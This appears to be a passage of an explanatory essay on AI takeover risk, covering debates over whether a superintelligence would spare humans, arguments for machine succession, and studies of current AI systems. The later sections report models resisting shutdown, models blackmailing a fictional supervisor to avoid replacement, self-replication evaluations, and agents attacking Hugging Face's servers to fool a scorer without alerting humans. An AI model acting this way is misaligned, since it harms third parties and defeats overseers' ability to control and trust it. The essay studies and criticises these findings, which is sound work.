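The machines in the film feed the dead to the living, which doesn't solve the problem. A body contains roughly 700 million joules, and a living person uses 8.6 million a day, so each corpse would feed one prisoner for less than three months, and the rest of the food would have to come from elsewhere. The film also mentions a form of fusion, but machines with fusion power would have no use for human batteries.

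### The price of leaving the Earth alone

The Earth is a small target for sunlight. With a radius $r$ of 6,370 kilometres and a distance $d$ from the Sun of 150 million kilometres, it receives a fraction

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

of the Sun's output, or less than half a billionth. A machine with collectors all round the Sun could leave a gap for the Earth and hardly notice the difference. Even if it kept the Earth's whole yearly path clear, with collectors just inside the Earth's orbit, it would give up only about 0.004 per cent of the light.

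A superintelligence could also keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might boil the oceans and move people into a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources a machine could eventually reach, and that keeping people only as software might require a trillionth.

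Most of this loss would come from delay, because a machine that kept the Earth liveable would have to build more slowly at first. Greenblatt expects the delay to be less than a month, and thinks it would very likely be less than a year. If the machine had ten billion years to use what it gathered, a month would be less than a hundred-billionth of that time.

A delay matters much more in a race. If two rival AIs double their industries every month, the one that waits a month to protect people will have half as much industry as the other, and could lose everything. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An impatient AI might also refuse to wait, but Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less attractive in the first place.

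### Would a little concern be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that a superintelligence could spare the Earth by giving up very little, but doesn't think this makes it likely to do so. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could afford it, but he would only send the money if he wanted to. Yudkowsky argues that a machine that didn't care about people wouldn't want to leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth.

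Yudkowsky uses the analogy only to rebut the claim that the size of the solar system would protect us from a misaligned machine. It works well for that purpose, but it isn't evidence about how likely a machine is to care about us even a little.

This is the main disagreement between Soares and Christiano in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares wanted to show that a completely indifferent AI would kill people. Christiano replied that sparing humans would take so few resources that even a tiny preference about their survival would outweigh them. He argued that humanity would spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things it barely cares about, including fictional characters and gods that most people doubt exist. He saw many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it, because minds tend to acquire messy preferences. He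 could accept a 50 per cent chance that it wouldn't care at all, but found much greater confidence unjustified.

Soares answers that making an AI care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks an AI might well care about something rather like humans, but it might then replace us with an improved version, which he would count as killing us. Similarly, people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

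Soares identifies a gap in Christiano's argument, since a slight preference for beings like us doesn't necessarily protect the ones who already exist. But Soares's view requires confidence about how minds that nobody has yet built would develop. Language models begin by imitating people, most of whom care at least a little about strangers and animals, so it seems fairly natural for them to pick up some weak concern for humans. Nobody knows whether that concern would survive the later training that makes a system much more capable.

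A machine that wanted less could also leave us alone. Yudkowsky answers that if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. People would therefore be safe only until someone built an ambitious machine, unless humans or the easygoing machines prevented that.

Redwood Research published Greenblatt's attempt to put numbers on the dispute. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because others would reward it. He gives a 15 per cent chance that such a motive would fail, for instance because of a race between AIs. People would then survive the industrial expansion with a probability of about

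$$0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72.$$

He raises this a little because some AIs might not want rapid growth. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that the expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of extinction. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

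Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on the first number, the chance that the AI would have even a slight motive to spare people. One commenter couldn't justify putting that chance above 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent in the same calculation gives only about a 13 per cent chance of surviving the expansion. The commenter reasoned that anyone who could make an AI care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too.

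If a takeover has a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, then Hubinger's 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade implies a 40 per cent chance of a takeover, unless AI causes extinction in some other way. Someone who expects every takeover to kill everyone would reach the same extinction estimate with only a 10 per cent chance of a takeover. People who agree on the risk of extinction could therefore have very different estimates of the risk of a takeover.

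### Would it trade with people?

A common argument for peace comes from economics. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. MIRI's example has two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
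| Total without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both buns and hot dogs, but its advantage is larger in buns. It makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with what it wanted after less work.

The law compares trading with not trading. It doesn't compare trading with taking the other country's land. A machine has a selfish reason to leave people on their land only if

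$$V_{\text{trade}} > V_{\text{land}} - C,$$

where $V_{\text{trade}}$ is the value of what people would give it, $V_{\text{land}}$ is the value of what it could do with their land, and $C$ is the cost of taking it. People are better off if $C$ is high, as it may be today, but a superintelligence that had already won would face a very low $C$. Yudkowsky's historical example is horses, whose labour stopped being worth the cost of their hay once people had cars. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could turn human bodies into a better trading partner.

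Others might still reward an AI for sparing humans. Christiano and Greenblatt both discuss aliens who might trade with an AI to keep humans alive. Christiano also suggests that people who kept control of their AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a war against humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether its victory was real would then have a reason to be kind. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it was in such a simulation, and expected a hundredth of a universe as its reward, kindness would be worth $10^{-8}$ of a universe to it. That is ten times what it would give up if kindness took a billionth of a universe.

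Soares finds such arguments relatively implausible, though he doesn't rule out a small future for people on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. An obvious weakness of the simulation argument is that we can assume any reward and any probability we like. It also requires an AI that takes such bargains seriously and someone able and willing to offer them.

### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control of the world without any machine attacking them. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and five colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes it as a build-up of local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them sensible. A company that lets AI set its prices may do better than one that doesn't, and a minister with an AI adviser may make fewer mistakes. After enough of these decisions, people might be unable to change course even if they all wanted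 to. *The Veto Variable* notes that no single misaligned act is necessary and that humans could keep their formal authority throughout.

Governments might also stop listening to citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use, argues that states respond to people largely because they need people's work and support. If most revenue came from taxing AI, that reason would weaken. The paper compares such a state to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which rely largely on oil revenue, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their rulers share some of the oil money but little of their power, so the comparison suggests that people displaced by AI could be comfortable and still have no say in government.

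AI could also change culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle notice when they lose income or political influence, but may not notice when AI changes their values, because they would judge the change by their new values. This makes it harder to rely on voters or consumers to object. It also makes the claim hard to check, because people might be content whether or not AI had changed their values.

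*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A financial crash, a war or a popular revolt against automation could interrupt it and give people a chance to take back decisions from AI. This would be harder if nobody remembered how to run the power grid without AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction, but disempowerment could lead to extinction. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional harm, people first lose their economic importance, then become a minority of voters with little political power, and later lose their farmland. By the time they protest, they can't stop the machines from taking it. Even if people lost control peacefully, their survival would depend on whether the machines cared enough about them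 to leave them some land.

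## Would replacement by machines be a loss?

Most people who discuss the Skynet scenario assume that a world of computers without people would be a catastrophe. A few prominent AI researchers and philosophers think instead that machines could succeed humanity much as children succeed their parents, and that people should welcome this. They generally don't defend killing anyone, but those who reject their view have to explain what exactly would be lost.

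### Machines as children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec argued for seeing thinking machines as humanity's descendants. He described two kinds of inheritance, one carried by genes and the other by culture, which is held in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still depends on human bodies, but once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, he wrote, that dependence will end and our DNA "will find itself out of a job".

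To welcome that prediction, one must also accept that what matters most about people is their culture, not their bodies, and that the machines would carry on the parts worth keeping. A book description on AbeBooks quotes Moravec as writing that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values". In the Skynet scenario they don't, and a misaligned AI could inherit all our knowledge of physics but have no reason to preserve our music.

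The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt's *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile of Moravec. Moravec's idea still has followers. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) retells an AI researcher's account of a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

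Hugo de Garis's Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines, care more about power than about kinship. De Garis writes in *The Artilect War* (2008) that even a hand-held machine could process information a trillion trillion times as fast as a human brain. Such machines could explore and understand the universe, and the Cosmists find human concerns pathetic in comparison. They assume that the more a mind can do, the more it matters. Few people apply that assumption to one another, since hardly anyone thinks a physicist's life is worth more than that of someone who struggles with arithmetic.

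De Garis's Terrans, who oppose the machines, complain that the Cosmists are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. He usually ends his talks by asking the audience whether humanity should build the machines even though they might wipe us out. The votes split somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40. They are hard to interpret, since someone could vote yes because she thinks the risk is small or because she thinks the machines would be worth it.

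### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award and helped to develop machine learning from rewards, set out an argument for succession in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
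4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. His fourth step is close to what people who fear the Skynet scenario predict. Toby Walsh's complaint that such predictions confuse intelligence with power applies to both.

Even if all four steps are right, succession could turn out well or badly, as Sutton accepts. His reasons for optimism are separate. He thinks the universe is moving from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work, such as plants and people, to things that intelligent beings design. He sees this as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change, and that we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring. In his talk *The future of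 AI* (2026), he recommended meeting them with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Patel replied that kinship isn't much reassurance, since the Nazis were human too and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He added that someone in tsarist Russia could want change and still ask what kind before supporting it. He proposed teaching AI systems to be honest and to refuse to do harm, as parents teach their children without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable succession would be voluntary only for the people who want it.

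Arena's *The Silicon Man* goes further and suggests that building superintelligence could be the purpose of human life. It starts from Elon Musk's remark that humanity looks like a "biological bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing left to do. The essay also gives a good reason to doubt this idea, an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If we learned that aliens had bred us for food, we would know our purpose, but we wouldn't find our lives more meaningful. The essay replies that building superintelligence is a grander purpose than being food, and a more personal one because AI learns from everything people have written. But it also accepts that the machines might destroy everything we care about, which would make our purpose uncomfortably similar to being bred for food.

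### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller made the most careful case for succession in 2017. As Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, presents it, the argument has four main premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with every morally important feature of natural ones, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
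3. If we can make life much better for those who come after us without giving up much ourselves, we should do it, even if our choice changes who comes to exist.
4. Land, energy and materials would produce more well-being if we spent them on such creatures than if we spent them on humans.

He therefore argues that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation would have fewer human children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to replace ourselves, but thinks it would be the decent thing to do.

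Shiller defends premise 3, which looks like the easiest to reject, with an argument about future people. Suppose a country decides to keep burning coal. The decision affects where people work and whom they meet, so the people alive a century later are not the ones who would otherwise have been born. They live in a hotter world, but they can't say that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think the decision was wrong. Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If that gives us a reason not to choose a worse-off population, he sees no good way to deny that it also gives us a reason to choose a better-off one.

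He answers three objections. If struggle and imperfection make lives better, designers could build the right amount into machines, which is unlikely to be the amount that evolution happened to give us. If medicine could perfect humans instead, those humans would still need farmland and living space. And if variety is valuable, artificial minds could vary far more than people do, and a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

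The condition that we must lose little by being replaced is a bigger problem than Shiller allows. Many people want grandchildren, and many would find their own work less meaningful if nobody came after them. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring could help by providing a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. But this would comfort only people who could accept a machine as an heir.

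Voluntary extinction would also require nearly everyone to volunteer. If 1 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people refused and kept having enough children to replace themselves, there would still be 83 million humans. A succession that respected people's choices would therefore probably end with humans and machines sharing the world.

None of this helps justify the Skynet scenario. Shiller's argument is about people designing minds that would live well, then peacefully giving way to them. A misaligned superintelligence would have goals that nobody chose, and it would take over the Earth without human consent.

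### Nobody there to benefit

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland with no children", a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything now on Earth but no being that is conscious or whose welfare matters.

Moravec usually replies to this kind of worry by imagining a person's neurons being replaced one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person would go on behaving as before, and it is hard to say at which replacement the experience would stop. Shiller gives a similar argument and admits it is open to debate. He also says it is very reasonable to think we could never know whether a machine was conscious.

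Moravec then asked Platt how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it seemed conscious and said it was. This argument has become less persuasive because language models learn from text in which people often describe their feelings, so a model would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. The neuron argument doesn't apply to them directly either, because nobody made them by copying a brain part by part.

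The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questions whether moral status depends on consciousness. As Qureshi and Wiblin summarise his view, a creature on the sea floor that experiences only a faint brightness might have no moral claim on us even though it is conscious. A being with real desires might have such a claim even if it feels nothing, because events can go well or badly for it. If he is right, the advanced society without consciousness that Bostrom imagines might still contain beings that matter morally.

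### What one missing value could do

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future which doesn't inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand, but he doesn't expect one to come about if humans give up control of the future.

He gives examples of minds that share nearly all of our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feelings of discovery and friendship but not care whether it had discovered anything or had a friend. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, as in Bostrom's park.

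Yudkowsky thinks human boredom is an accident of evolution, so a superintelligence might not share it. An efficient machine would explore only as long as exploring was worthwhile, then settle on the best option it had found and repeat it. If its goals didn't include variety, it would have no reason to see this as a mistake.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong if it means that any difference in values ruins the future. People's values differ too, yet few of us believe that a world run by a stranger's values would be worthless. Yudkowsky himself says that the loss of some values, but not all, would destroy everything. The danger is greatest with a machine that pursues one narrow goal as far as it can. Shiller could accept all of this, since he wants designers to choose our successors' minds with care. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how hard that would be.

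### Three planets

Two common views about what makes an outcome better or worse give very different verdicts on a world without people. The first counts only the interests of particular people, meaning those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for one of them, and creating a happy new person does nobody a favour. The second adds up the welfare $w_i$ of everyone who ever lives,

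$$W = \sum_i w_i,$$

and prefers the larger total.

| Planet | Counting only particular people | Summing all welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Computers prove theorems and feel nothing | A catastrophe if they killed people, but no loss if people had willingly died out | A catastrophe either way, if human lives are mostly good |
| Computers run happy simulated minds | The same verdict as above, however happy the minds | Probably a huge improvement, even after a massacre |
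| Minds descend from willing humans | No loss, if everyone was willing and got what they wanted | Depends on how many minds there are and how well they live |

The verdict on the massacre follows from the number of minds that computers could simulate. If a simulated mind used 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the sunlight that the Earth absorbs could run $6\times10^{15}$ of them. Suppose that killing 8.3 billion people took 40 good years from each of them. If the simulated minds were as happy as people, together they would make up for all the lost years in about half an hour.

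Many people will take this as a reason to reject simple summing. Killing someone wrongs that person, and making someone else happy doesn't undo the wrong. People who believe this can still care about total welfare, as long as nobody is murdered to increase it. But counting only particular people also has an odd result. If the last humans went willingly, there would be nothing to regret about a planet of machines that prove theorems and feel nothing.

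Neither view gives weight to humanity itself. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers object to extinction because it would prevent so many future lives, while others think humanity is worth conserving as a valuable thing that already exists. For the second group, the happy simulated minds would not replace humanity, just as a splendid new building doesn't replace a cathedral demolished to make room for it.

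The third planet sounds the most attractive, but keeping it voluntary is hard. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a version in which robot companies pay taxes that support everyone in a lifelong, comfortable retirement. Anyone who wants to become a machine may do so, but must give up the vote, the income and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space. Moravec expected these "ex-humans" to compete there with runaway robot companies, and the losers to be consumed for their materials. He added that this might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on Earth before converting. So although the first emigrants would go willingly, later ones might leave because they had fallen dangerously far behind.

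### Facts and values

Whether the computers on a planet feel anything is a question of fact, even if nobody knows how to answer it. So are the questions of whether succession is inevitable and whether designers can give a machine the values they intend. Evidence could in principle resolve disagreements about all three, but it wouldn't settle whether happiness for new minds can make up for killing existing people, whether unfelt desires count, or whether humanity is worth conserving for its own sake. Whether a mind copied into a computer is still the same person is harder to classify, because two people could agree on everything that happened during the copying and still disagree about whether the person survived.

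Values also affect how much certainty people need about the facts. Someone who simply sums welfare could favor replacement without being confident that machines can be conscious. At 20 watts each, the Earth's sunlight could run about 720,000 simulated minds for every person alive. If those minds would be as happy as people, a chance of consciousness just above one in 720,000 would be enough to favor replacement. But if they would be miserable, their suffering would add up on the same scale. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that the biological limits on how much joy or suffering a human can feel may not apply to machines.

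Even someone who would welcome happy machines therefore has good reason to find out what they feel, if anything, before giving them the planet. The decision can wait, because machines could use nearly all of the Sun's light without taking any that reaches the Earth. People could still decide to make way for the machines after learning that they were conscious and happy, but if humans were already gone and the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

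## What do tests and incidents with current AI systems show?

If the power-seeking argument is right, a machine with almost any goal has reason to resist shutdown and to take resources that help it reach that goal. Researchers have seen AI systems do both. So far, these systems have mostly been pursuing small goals that people set, such as finishing a maths quiz or passing a test.

### Resisting shutdown

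Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the best-known experiment on shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned the model that fetching the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

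In those runs nobody had told the models to accept shutdown, so they may just have been trying to finish their task. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered the figure to 67 per cent. It dropped to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

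Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models reach their answers, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, report a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. Their standard for compliance was stricter than Palisade's. The model had to fetch the next problem immediately, and even looking around first counted as a failure.

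| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user says a shutdown notice may come and asks Gemini to comply | 84% |
| The user adds that shutdown matters more than the maths | 100% |
| The user also says that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after Gemini has finished the maths | 100% |

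The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive. A model that cared about its own existence should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and the end of the quiz would have given it no reason to comply. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

Gemini may also have mistaken the shutdown notice for part of the challenge. Its written reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the runs where it failed to comply without any advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of failures after the user had asked it to comply. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player may well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

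A perfect record over 1,000 runs still leaves room for rare failures. If a model resisted in 0.3 per cent of cases, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be

$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

So the experiment can't rule out a failure rate of that size with much confidence, and at that rate a model would resist about 3,000 of every million shutdown requests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs in their own set-up, so small differences in phrasing matter a good deal.

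The researchers conclude that the models were trying to finish the task, and that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. A commenter objected that instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, since a machine can rediscover the value of staying on each time it is given a task. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can add a rule that overrides it, but a lasting goal of the machine's own might persist whatever the user says.

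Thorstad thinks Palisade's results provide very little evidence about catastrophe. Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance to shutdown that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to predict a takeover from the experiment. But without an instruction about shutdown, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time, and people who use AI agents will often forget to write one.

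### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published a study, led by Aengus Lynch, of what it called agentic misalignment. In its best-known scenario, a model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown in 96 per cent of runs.

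Conflicting instructions can't explain all of this. In another version, the researchers gave the models no particular goal, and the emails said the replacement system would have the same goals as the current one. Most models still used blackmail. According to a passage from the study that a reader quoted under Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, some models distrusted the claim about the replacement, some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and some invented ethical rules that permitted it. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell how much of the behavior came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

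The set-up was suspicious because the model learned a damaging secret and a deadline at the same time, and had few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in about 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. Suspicion went with better behaviour in this case, but Gemini's suspicion that it was in a puzzle seems to have encouraged it to evade shutdown. Bad behaviour therefore can't generally be dismissed because it happened in a test, since a model that suspects a test may behave either better or worse than it would otherwise.

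### Copying itself and earning money

Yufei He and colleagues looked for a wider range of instrumental goals in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They suspected that models trained mainly with rewards for solving problems would pursue such goals more than models trained on human approval, and built a set of tests to compare the two. In some early trials, a model told to make money unexpectedly tried to replicate itself. Omohundro predicted this kind of behaviour for his chess robot, but we can't tell from a few striking cases how common it would be outside a test.

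An AI system that wanted to copy itself would also need to know how. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the relevant skills with tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks that banks require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tasks. On those tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time.

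AISI thought those models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. To escape in reality, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. As a rough illustration, a system with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would have only a 13 per cent chance of getting through all of them. But if it could try twenty times without consequences, it would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the risk depends heavily on whether people notice the failed attempts.

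Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a model could copy itself in the real world or, AISI adds, that it would try to do so unprompted.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest evidence about motives comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of cyber-security tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program using one particular flaw, which the test's makers estimate is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the targets. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's servers.

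Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how OpenAI would score them. They had already worked out the answers using a forbidden method, but thought that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using it. They hoped that Hugging Face's servers held clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

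The team used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or infrastructure of more general use | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

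METR's team had no time to check these classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its actions. But the overall result is consistent with the agents' messages, most of which were about ways to cheat.

Confusion over instructions explains much less here than it did in the shutdown experiments. The task allowed only one method, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. Only a handful considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. This is evidence that a clear rule will not reliably override the goal in an agent's instructions.

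Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another asked the group for permission to email a real researcher for access to some data. A third vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the second agent obeyed. But this restraint rarely changed what the group did. Having so many other agents present may have made matters worse, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases.

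The agents were also surprisingly willing to end their own runs. Several volunteered for experiments that could crash them or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help others. One agent, which still had a very large computing budget, hesitated but agreed after its peers pressured it. It judged that its attempt was probably already worthless, and wrote "Sacrifice rational". This is unlike Skynet, but it fits Omohundro's argument that survival matters only while it helps achieve the goal.

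### Taking resources for a narrow end

OpenAI's agents behaved in some ways like Omohundro's chess robot, but they broke into other people's computers to pass a test rather than to win games. They took passwords and computing resources because these were useful, and most of them didn't care about anything else enough to stop. So the attack supports the claim that agents pursuing an ordinary goal may take what they need from others.

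The incident gives much less support to the claim that AI systems would take everything. The agents' interest in Hugging Face depended on what its servers might reveal about the scorer. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest when a search there found no link to the test. A large share of the agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some of those locked out noticed that they had lost access and decided to wait. A system trying to take control of the world would have had good reason to secure lasting access, hide from people and put copies of itself elsewhere. METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but their reasoning about how to avoid human detection was rare and weak.

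These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, which ended on 13 July, and some agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. METR's team noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less certain than the finding that they attacked Hugging Face.

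A narrow goal doesn't limit the harm an AI can do. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company over a test score that they could have gotten without the attack. If the task had been harder and the agents more capable, they might have taken much more. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

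### Did stories about evil machines cause this?

Language models learn from text that includes *The Terminator*, decades of similar fiction and many writings about how AI might betray its makers. A model playing the part of an AI assistant might therefore behave badly because AIs do so in stories. If so, warnings about hostile AI could make hostile behavior more likely.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several fairly small language models from scratch on different text. One received ordinary web text. Another received web text without most of the material about AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. Two more received the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced a difficult choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The models then answered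 questions that each offered a good and a bad course of action for an AI, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to itself.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
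| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The hostile documents had a small effect, which disappeared on questions about other scenarios. Picking answers at random would give 50 per cent, so a rise from 45 to 51 per cent may not mean that the model had learned to be villainous. The good examples had a far larger effect that carried over to unfamiliar scenarios. Removing most text about AI also helped, which suggests that what people write about AI influences how models expect an AI to act.

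Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one that had read about well-behaved AI. The model that had read the hostile documents did better than the ordinary one. But Tice and colleagues found that adding such documents in some other ways did leave a model worse after the further training.

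These results can't isolate the effect of fiction, because the added documents included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots, and the filter removed factual writing as well as stories about villains. The tests also asked models to choose between two written answers, which is very different from working independently on a computer for a week.

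Imitation of fiction is a plausible part of the explanation for the blackmail, because the scenario reads like a thriller. It seems a weaker explanation for the Hugging Face attack. The agents did use words such as "collective" and "permadeath", which may well come from games and science fiction, but they were trying to find out how their test would be marked, and few films are about that. A habit of chasing high scores, learned from training that rewards success, fits that behaviour better. A capable system that was only imitating fiction could still be dangerous, because it could copy Skynet's actions and do the same damage without sharing its fears.

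### Could evidence prove the extinction forecasts wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that claims about AI causing human extinction are not falsifiable, meaning no evidence could show them wrong. She told CNN that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

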